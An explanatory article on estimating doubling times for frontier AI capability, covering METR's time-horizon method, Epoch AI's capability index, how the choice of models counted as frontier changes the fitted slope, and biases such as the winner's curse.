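# Fitting trend lines to frontier AI models: how doubling times are estimated and how much they depend on which models are counted

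## What a frontier trend line is and what a doubling time means

To measure how fast AI is improving, analysts often plot the scores of the most capable models against their release dates and fit a line through the points. They usually quote the line's doubling time, which is how long the score on the line takes to double. The best-known example is the chart on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help. Its chart plots a measure called the time horizon against release date.

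Each point is one model, and its height is the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR's statistical model gives the AI an even chance of success. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizons are also estimates, and some are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

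The line represents the claim that, across all the points, the best available horizon has grown by a constant factor per unit of time. Individual models can fall above or below it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. METR has since revised the measurement. The original version, TH1, eventually used 170 tasks, and TH1.1, from January 2026, uses 228. TH2 accompanies METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

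### Why the line is straight

Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A horizon that starts at 1 minute and doubles every 212 days grows to 2 minutes, then 4, 8 and 16. On an ordinary axis, this series makes a curve that stays near the bottom for years and then rises steeply. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to get there from 1, so the logarithms of this series are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. They increase by the same amount every 212 days, so they form a straight line when plotted against time. An analyst who fits a straight line to the logarithm of a score (a log-linear fit) is therefore assuming exponential growth.

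The equation of the line is

log₂(score) = a + b × date

With dates in days, b is the slope in doublings per day and a is the height of the line on whichever day the analyst counts as zero. One doubling adds exactly 1 to the left-hand side, and the line needs 1/b days to rise by 1. Hence

doubling time = 1/b

growth per year = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

Some papers use natural logarithms. The doubling time is then 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the slope.

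These are the conversions for four estimates of the same quantity:

| Estimate | Release dates of the models | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 1.7 | 3.3× | 11× |
| METR, TH1.1, with TH1 values for the oldest models | since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6× | 13× |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9× | 48× |
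| METR, TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17× | 295× |

A small change in doubling time affects the yearly growth factor much more at the bottom of the table, where doubling times are short, than at the top. Shortening a doubling time of 212 days by two weeks raises growth per year from 3.3-fold to 3.6-fold, while shortening one of 89 days by two weeks raises it from 17-fold to 29-fold. Two analysts whose estimates of a short doubling time differ by only days can therefore forecast very different growth for the next year.

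### What a doubling time leaves out

A doubling time depends only on the line's slope, which can be right even when the line's height is wrong. Suppose METR had overestimated the human time for every task by the same factor. Each horizon would be too long by that factor and its logarithm too high by a constant amount, so correcting the mistake would lower the whole line without changing the slope, b. The trends in 50% and 80% time horizons are a real example of nearly parallel lines. An 80% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. Kwa and colleagues found that these horizons followed a similar trend to the 50% horizons but were roughly five times shorter. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, which at 212 days each puts the 80% line about sixteen months behind the 50% line.

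METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), let it vary, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task would change the slope of the trend line, and so the doubling time. For example, if METR's stronger human testers tended to get the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

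When the time horizon doubles, capability in any wider sense need not double with it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In the new estimates, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. Fast doubling in that range could reflect fairly modest improvement in the models, and a perfectly straight line on the chart does not imply that they improved at a steady rate.

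### Fitting the best models

Any two models are enough to draw a trend line, but its doubling time depends on which two are chosen. In TH1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or 113 days per doubling. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, there were 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or 151 days per doubling.

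The usual way to fit a line using all the points is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, measured here in doublings. For these three models, the least-squares line has a doubling time of 155 days. It passes above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 78 minutes compared with the 60 METR measured, and below the other two models.

R-squared is the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The three-model line has an R-squared of 0.99, which is unremarkable because almost any three points that climb this far will lie close to a straight line.

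An upper envelope is a line or curve that lies on or above all the points and touches the highest of them. The line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is an upper envelope for the three models because it touches both and passes over Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 92 minutes. Unlike a least-squares line, which runs through the middle of the points, an envelope is not affected by models that fall below it.

A record model is one that scored higher at its release than every model before it (labeled "state of the art" or "SOTA" on many charts). In TH1.1, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. Claude Opus 4 came out a month later with 101 minutes, so it was not a record model. GPT-5 set a new record in August with 214 minutes.

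An inclusion rule decides which of the released models enter the fit. One such rule counts every record model and no others, and analysts can choose from several alternatives. The post *WeirdML time horizons* applies this rule to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fits a line to ten successive record models and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8. (The human times are language-model guesses, because the author could not pay people to do the tasks.) As a rough check, the horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a factor of 95, or 6.6 doublings in 32 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.9 months.

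A frontier trend line leaves out most of the models that companies release because many of them were never meant to be the best. Developers put out small versions that are cheap to run or can run on a laptop, and other companies follow the leaders some months later with models that match existing ones. A line through every release would describe the typical new product, and its slope would depend on how many cheap models came out each year.

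In the three-model example, adding an imaginary small model with a 40-minute horizon, released on the same day as Opus 4.5, raises the least-squares doubling time from 155 days to 195. The upper envelope doesn't change, and neither does the frontier, because Opus 4.5 is still the most capable model available.

The other lines are useful for other questions. Someone worried about misuse of models that anyone can download would fit only downloadable models. A company planning its budget might fit the best model below a certain price at each date. Claims like "AI capability doubles every four months" are about the most that AI can do at a given date, so the right population for them is the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at each date under a stated inclusion rule.

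METR's practice depends on this restriction. When it moved to TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. One of several reasons it gave was that some of the missing models were far from the frontier when they were released and so were unlikely to change the trend. That is correct if the trend line is fitted only to frontier models, but in a fit to all models, the points farthest from the rest can change the slope most.

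METR has limited capacity and doesn't measure every available model, so it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable ones. A model that sets a record on the chart has set it only among the models METR has measured.

### Where the idea comes from

Technological forecasters were already fitting trends to the best performers in the 1960s, using envelope curves. Progress in a single technology tends to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then leveling off as the technology nears its physical limits. Propeller aircraft got faster for decades and then mostly stopped improving. By then jets were on their own S-curve, and rockets followed. A forecaster who extended the propeller curve would have predicted that speeds would stagnate. Forecasters using the envelope method instead drew one smooth curve along the tops of the successive S-curves and extended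 that.

Robert Ayres, a physicist and economist, was among the advocates of envelope curves and published *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* in 1969. A forecaster using the method trusts that a new technology will arrive on schedule, without having to know what it will be. In *Turning Point*, an article about the end of exponential growth, Ayres (2006) cited his old defence of envelope curves and again justified that trust by arguing that the economy has "a lot of inertia", so the future is more likely to continue past trends than to break with them. He called this the strongest argument for continued growth.

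Most of this also applies to frontier lines in AI forecasting. Later models reached 320 minutes, not GPT-4 itself, so the trend exists only across successive models. One difference is that an AI model usually appears on the chart as a single point at its release date, whereas a 1960s technology had a whole curve. Another is that most analysts now fit the line to record-setting models by least squares, so it runs through the middle of the records and about half of them lie above it. It is a frontier line because it is fitted to record-setting models, but it is not an envelope in the strict sense.

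### The choices in order

Estimating a doubling time requires the following choices, roughly in this order. Most published estimates differ in more than one of them.

1. The score, and the tasks behind it. It has to be a quantity that can sensibly double. A time horizon can, whereas a percentage of questions answered correctly runs out of room at 100.
2. The inclusion rule. The analyst also has to decide what to do about models that nobody has tested.
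3. The fitting method: least squares through the chosen points, an envelope over them, or something that gives less weight to poorly measured models.
4. Whether a straight line on the logarithmic axis describes the points at all, or whether a bend or another curve does as well.
5. The uncertainty interval, and which sources of error go into it.
6. The start date. In TH1.1 a start in 2024 in place of 2023 takes the doubling time from 131 days to 89.
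7. How far past the last data point to extend the line, if at all.

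## Choosing the capability score

Fitting a trend requires one number per model, and the choice of number determines whether "doubling" is meaningful. Analysts commonly use three kinds: accuracy, the share of a benchmark's questions that a model gets right; a time horizon, a task length in minutes; and a capability index, a single score estimated jointly from many benchmarks. Only the time horizon has its own doubling time, and critics dispute what a doubling means.

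### Accuracy

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep doubling. A score of 40% can double once, to 80%, but a log-linear fit would then predict 160%. Accuracy also cannot distinguish between models that all score 0%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

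An analyst can remove the ceiling by using odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. A score of 50% gives odds of 1, 67% gives 2, 80% gives 4 and 89% gives 8, so odds can keep doubling, though in practice they stop when the only questions left are those with faulty answer keys. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) accepts that odds make a proper scale, but only for answering the questions on a given benchmark. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test has 2.25 times the odds of someone who gets 4, but nobody would conclude that they are 2.25 times as good at maths.

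### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This averages the times on a logarithmic scale, so one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated that the ordinary mean would make the times about 25% longer, which would not change the doubling time if the percentage were the same for short and long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian, reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead.

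Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For each model, METR fits the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight in the fit. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

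With natural logarithms, the same equation is easier to read in terms of odds:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 has odds of success of 1 on a 60-minute task, which is a 50% chance. On a 12-minute task, its odds are 5^0.86, or about 4, which is an 80% chance. On a five-hour task, its odds are about a quarter, which is a 20% chance.

To get the 80% horizon, set the odds to 4 and solve for t:

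80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, a fifth if β is 0.86, and a tenth if β is 0.6. The formula also gives a 99% horizon (17 seconds for the model above), but METR doesn't report one. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take around 300 very diverse tasks at each length, with almost no errors in them.

The base-2 logarithm of the 80% horizon is log₂ h − 2/β. If β were the same for every model, the trend in 80% horizons would lie a constant 2/β doublings below the trend in 50% horizons and have the same doubling time. METR's doubling times at the two thresholds are nearly equal. The first version of its paper gave 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, and the revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives 207 and 204 days.

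The agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Kwa warns that the curve can't fit the top and the bottom of a model's results independently. A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve, and therefore a lower 80% horizon.

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

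The logistic curve is used for convenience, and other curves are defensible. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) tests about ten alternatives, including curves with thicker tails and simple rolling averages. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Much of the difference comes from easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

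This affects a doubling time more when the trend line covers a shorter period. A 35% cut removes 0.62 of a doubling. If it applied only to Claude Opus 4.5 and not to earlier models, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would lengthen from 151 days to 167. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, a period of only nine months, it would lengthen from 113 days to 152.

The choice of curve mattered less on a collection of mathematical programming problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's method with a curve in which a model's success rate decays exponentially with the time a human needs to solve the problem. The two methods ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude.

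In METR's comparison, a logistic curve with one β shared by all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Sharing β makes the 50% and 80% doubling times equal by construction.

### Capability indices

An index can cover a longer stretch of progress than any single benchmark because new benchmarks take over as old ones fill up. Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

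score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula is nearly the same as METR's, except that METR sets a task's difficulty from how long the task takes humans, while here D is fitted together with C and α.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put different benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose α is 1 throughout and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. Model X scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. Model Y scores 88%, so its capability is 2. Y scores only 27% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be one unit above Y's capability, at 3. If model Z scores 50% on the harder benchmark, its capability is also 3. The method therefore places X and Z three units apart, even though they were never tested on the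 same benchmark.

Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in this way, by least squares. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the fit unchanged, as would halving all of them and doubling every α. The researchers therefore set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

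These choices leave the index without a meaningful doubling time. The record models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, doubling GPT-5's score of 2.65 would take 4.8 years. If the researchers had set zero at GPT-4, GPT-5 would score 1.05 and doubling that would take 1.9 years, even though the models and their rate of improvement would be the same. Epoch AI later changed the scale, and GPT-5 scores about 150 on the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

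Progress on an index can still be measured by its slope. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. The ratio between two slopes doesn't depend on the index's zero point or unit. Epoch AI estimates that progress went from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, and the pace would still have nearly doubled on any rescaled version of the index.

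The result might not hold if the researchers had assumed a curve other than the logistic. Lewis notes that the logistic curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% worth three, but thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend. The larger worry is that people write new benchmarks to tell the current models apart, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

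### Converting an index into a doubling time

Ho and colleagues also translate their index into time horizons. They took models that have both a capability score and a METR horizon, fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the others. The result, with an R-squared of 0.85, was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

At 0.55 units a year, the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 × 0.55, or 2.03, each year. The horizon therefore grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles every 0.693/2.03 years, or 4.1 months. (Ho and colleagues write "around 5 months" in their main text, but the calculation in their footnote gives about 4.) The interval on the slope alone gives a range from 3.4 to 5.0 months. The constant 4.58 doesn't affect the doubling time, so the position of the score's zero doesn't either.

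For individual models the conversion is rough:

| Model | Capability (Ho and colleagues) | Converted horizon | METR's horizon, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 3.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 214 min |

Some of the mismatch arises because Ho and colleagues used METR's older TH1 horizons. But the mismatch is much larger for the two Claude models than for the three OpenAI models, plausibly because METR's tasks mostly involve software. Ho and colleagues found some evidence that Anthropic's models are better at coding than their overall capability would suggest, a difference that a single score for general capability doesn't capture.

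The four-month estimate also depends on METR's data. The 0.55 comes from the index, but the 3.69 comes from METR's horizons, so a bias in how those horizons grow would bias the result. If the true figure were 10% higher or lower than 3.69, the doubling time would be 3.7 or 4.6 months, respectively. The conversion also assumes that the same straight line fits the whole range, including models released after it was fitted.

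The resulting doubling time, about 125 days, is close to the 131 days METR finds for models since 2023. This is unsurprising and only partly confirms METR's figure, because the estimate depends in part on METR's own work. The independent evidence is that the index rises in a roughly straight line over time, even though release dates aren't used to estimate it.

### Pretraining loss

AI companies have recently published a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) uses loss and the ECI, but not time horizon, to describe the progress of Anthropic's models. Like an index, loss has a slope but no natural doubling time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures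 that its models' log perplexity, a standard way of stating loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

Kaplan notes that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores, however, were 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap represents about nineteen months of progress, almost all of which an analyst tracking only loss would have missed.

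### Does the transformation create the trend?

METR's method turns modest gains in accuracy into doublings of the horizon, and some critics think the exponential trend comes from the method and not from the models. In *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, the user shash42 re-estimated the horizons without using data on which tasks each model had solved. The inputs were only overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a β of 0.7 for every model, and the result was the same kind of trend. shash42 concludes that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from assuming a logistic curve.

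According to one commenter, Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. On the horizon chart, Opus 4.5 scored roughly twice as high as GPT-5 and three times as high as o3. The commenter suggested that the same year of progress could look like a slowdown if plotted as accuracy.

METR's tasks run from about 1 second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain 6% of them. A model that solved every task up to some length and none beyond it would then need six more percentage points of accuracy to double its horizon. Lewis finds about the same rate in METR's actual results. At that rate, the nine-point accuracy gap between o3 and Opus 4.5 corresponds to one and a half doublings of the horizon, or a factor of 2.8.

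A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, replied in the comments that the logistic curve isn't responsible for the exponential trend. Replacing it with a deliberately crude straight line still produced an exponential trend, though with very wide error bars. The researcher said the trend arises because METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on those tasks have risen at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter had estimated the horizons from local averages, without assuming a curve, and found a similar trend.

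The researcher is therefore right on the narrow question about the logistic curve. The critics also have a point, because on a suite like METR's a steady rise in accuracy will always appear as exponential growth in the horizon. But the method doesn't make accuracy rise steadily. If models had stayed at 66% for a year, the horizon would not have changed. The method doesn't fix the doubling time either. In the idealised suite, the horizon would double every six months if accuracy rose by 12 percentage points a year, and every three months if it rose by 24.

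Because the horizon is based on human completion times, it is also less sensitive than accuracy to the number of easy tasks in the benchmark. If METR added a hundred tasks that take people ten seconds, every recent model's accuracy would jump, because recent models solve nearly all such tasks. The task length at which their success rate falls to one half would hardly change.

### Is every doubling worth the same?

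The objection still applies to the logarithmic scale. METR measures difficulty by human time, and each doubling of that time is an equal step on its chart. Lewis argues that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and that differences in ability multiply it. For example, Kwa and colleagues report that on issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, but few would call the maintainers 18 times as capable. If Lewis is right, exponential growth in the horizon corresponds to steady growth in ability.

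Kwa writes that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, since an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways when it does need help. After METR corrected a fitting error in March 2026, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which METR does not claim.

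In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used METR's own data to test whether each doubling of the time a task takes a person adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend but never go down, and fitted it to the models' results. The spline was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so human time in that range is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI.

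The flexible version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did, by all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

The flat stretch, from 2 minutes to 30, covers 3.9 doublings, or about seventeen months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Many fits also start inside this stretch, with GPT-4, whose estimated horizon is 3.5 minutes. The doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is 151 days, but it would be 131 days if GPT-4's true horizon were half as long and 179 days if it were twice as long.

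Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. Their model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.996, and more closely than the study's own corrected horizons do. METR's straight line therefore describes the trend in ability on these tasks well. But the ability scale, like an index, has an arbitrary zero and unit, so the trend has a slope but no doubling time. The doubling time comes from converting ability into minutes of human work, and that conversion is poor between 2 and 30 minutes.

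## Deciding which models count as the frontier

Once every model has a score, the analyst has to decide which scores enter the fit. At least six inclusion rules are reasonable:

- Record models only. Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI fit their index trends this way. The rule is easy to check, but a model that led for two days counts as much as one that led for six months.
- The top k models at each date, for example every model that ranked among the best three when it came out. This gives more points, so one lucky score matters less. It also favours developers that release several versions of the same model. At the end of June 2025, the three best models on Epoch AI's index were o3-pro, o3 and o4-mini, all from OpenAI.
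- The best model in each quarter or year. The points are evenly spaced, and a quarter without progress shows up in the data.
- Records that win by more than measurement error. This removes near ties but can leave very few points.
- A hand-picked list. The analyst can use knowledge that isn't in the scores, and readers have to trust the analyst's judgment. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, use a list of this kind to separate frontier models from the rest of the 41 they studied.
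- All models. The line then describes the typical release.

With METR's method, the choice of which models to count affects only the trend line. METR estimates each model's time horizon separately, so leaving a model out of the fit doesn't change the horizons of the others. A capability index estimates all its scores jointly, so removing a model from the index, and not just from the trend line, can shift the scores of the remaining models.

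### METR's rule

Kwa and colleagues describe 12 of their models as frontier and the other 4 as near-frontier. In its announcement of TH1.1, METR instead counts "SoTA" (state-of-the-art) models, which make up 17 of the 33 models in TH1 and 11 of the 14 in TH1.1. METR doesn't define the term there or say how it handles near ties. The share of SoTA models rose from about half to almost four fifths partly because METR chose not to re-measure some models that had been far from the frontier. The trend therefore depends on both which models METR chose to measure and which of those it chose to call state of the art.

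Whether a model counts as a record can depend on the task suite. In TH1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 8.5 minutes, a clear improvement on the original version's 5.4. In TH1.1, the later version has a horizon of 3.6 minutes and the original 3.5. The later version is still a record under a strict rule, but by only six seconds, and its confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes.

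Whether a model counts as frontier can also depend on the success threshold. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record at 20 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted from METR's figures in *tdko's Shortform*. Grok 4's lead at 50% was small. In TH1, METR gives it 109 minutes (interval 48 to 235), against 94 minutes for o3 (interval 48 to 165). METR did not re-measure Grok 4 for TH1.1, so in that version the record passes directly from o3 to GPT-5.

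### The same models under different rules

METR's announcement lists TH1 horizons for ten models released between February and November 2025. Seven of them set records: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5. Two of those records were very short. Opus 4.1 led for two days before GPT-5 arrived, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led for five days before Opus 4.5. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the horizons gives these doubling times:

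| Inclusion rule | Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 10 | 150 days |
| Record models | 7 | 147 days |
| Records that stood for at least a week | 5 | 125 days |
| Best model in each quarter | 4 | 124 days |
| Records whose whole interval lies above the previous such record | 2 | 115 days |

Leaving out the three models that were not records hardly matters here, because METR had mostly measured companies' leading models. Leaving out the two short-lived records shortens the doubling time by 22 days, raising growth from 5.6-fold to 7.6-fold a year. Most of that change comes from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its horizon was 173 minutes, compared with 289 for Opus 4.5, and the two models came out five days apart, so a least-squares line has to pass between their horizons.

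A strict record rule includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it set a record. But it led for only five days, so a trend meant to show what the best available model could do over the course of 2025 should give it less weight than GPT-5, which led for fifteen weeks. A best-in-quarter rule is better for that purpose, but it leaves only four points, and the last, Opus 4.5, has an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

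The choice among these rules matters less over a longer period. Epoch AI's fit for reasoning models uses 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026, which rise by 14.2 points a year. In the same data, the best models of each quarter rise by 14.4 points a year. Keeping only the seven records that clearly beat the previous clear record gives 14.0 points a year. These slopes differ by less than 3%, although the last rule discards almost half of the 13 records.

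A trend line fitted to all models rises much more slowly than one fitted to the frontier. The median model released in the first half of 2025 scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, and the median for the first half of 2026 was 149.4, a gain of 9.7 points. The best available score rose by 15.0 points over the year to the end of June 2026, from 147.5 to 162.5. If the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to the index, the doubling time for typical releases would be about one and a half times as long as the frontier's.

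| Score on Epoch AI's index | 2025 | 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model available at the end of June | 147.5 | 162.5 | 15.0 |
| Average of the three best at the end of June | 147.0 | 161.0 | 14.0 |
| Third-best model at the end of June | 146.4 | 158.7 | 12.3 |
| Median model released from January to June | 139.6 | 149.4 | 9.7 |

The slower gain for the median means that an analyst who includes more models in the fit will usually find a longer doubling time, at least while the best models are improving faster than the typical ones. Frontier progress wasn't necessarily overstated, though, because many of the 2026 releases were small or cheap versions.

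### Slow periods and first models

A trend line fitted only to record-setting models doesn't account for the time since the last record. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index. None of the models in Epoch AI's data from the next nine weeks beat it, and the closest, Claude Opus 5, scored 161.6. Epoch AI's fit uses only records, so it ends on 9 June and leaves out this pause.

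The best-in-quarter slope falls from 14.4 points a year to 13.7 if Opus 5 is added as the best new model of the third quarter, which was only half over when the data ended. Nine weeks is too short to establish a slowdown, but a fit that uses only record-setting models can't show one until a new record is set. Analysts can avoid this problem by plotting the best available score on fixed dates, whether or not it has changed.

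The start of a series has a similar problem, because the first model in any dataset is automatically a record. The earliest models in Epoch AI's dataset for this analysis are versions of Meta's LLaMA. The largest, LLaMA-65B, was released in February 2023 and scored 109.7. GPT-4, released less than three weeks later, scored 126.2. Epoch AI starts its trend for non-reasoning models at GPT-4, which it judges to be the first real frontier model in the data.

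The scores of the ten models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 rise by 6.4 points a year. Adding LLaMA-65B raises the slope to 9.8 and would shrink the speed-up that Epoch AI finds with reasoning models from 2.2-fold to 1.4-fold. Epoch AI's choice to exclude LLaMA-65B is better than a mechanical record rule, which would have counted it. OpenAI already had its GPT-3.5 models when LLaMA came out, and the earliest GPT-3.5 version in the dataset scores 113, so LLaMA-65B was probably never the best model available.

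Epoch AI also sorts the models into reasoning and non-reasoning by hand and identifies the record scores within each group. GPT-4.5 counts as a record with a score of 137.6 because no earlier non-reasoning model had scored higher, even though o1, a reasoning model, had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Both trends are useful, but only the higher one at any given date describes the frontier.

### Why record scores tend to be too high

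A model's measured horizon depends partly on luck, because a task suite that happens to suit the model makes its measured horizon longer than its true one. Picking the highest of several scores favors models that were lucky, so the best score overstates the best model's true capability on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The size of the effect depends on how many models are close to the top. Suppose n models are equally capable, and their measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The highest measured score will then exceed the true value by s × e(n) on average, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

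| Equally capable models, n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, e(n) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.87 |

If the number of near-tied models and the size of the errors stay the same, every record is too high by the same amount on average, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. The doubling time is biased only if either changes over time.

For example, suppose the true doubling time is 131 days, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and the field grows from 2 near-tied models to 10 over two years. The best score is too high by 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 doublings at the start and by 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 doublings at the end. The difference of 0.49 doublings looks like progress. True growth over the two years is 5.57 doublings, so the analyst measures 6.06 and calculates a doubling time of about 120 days.

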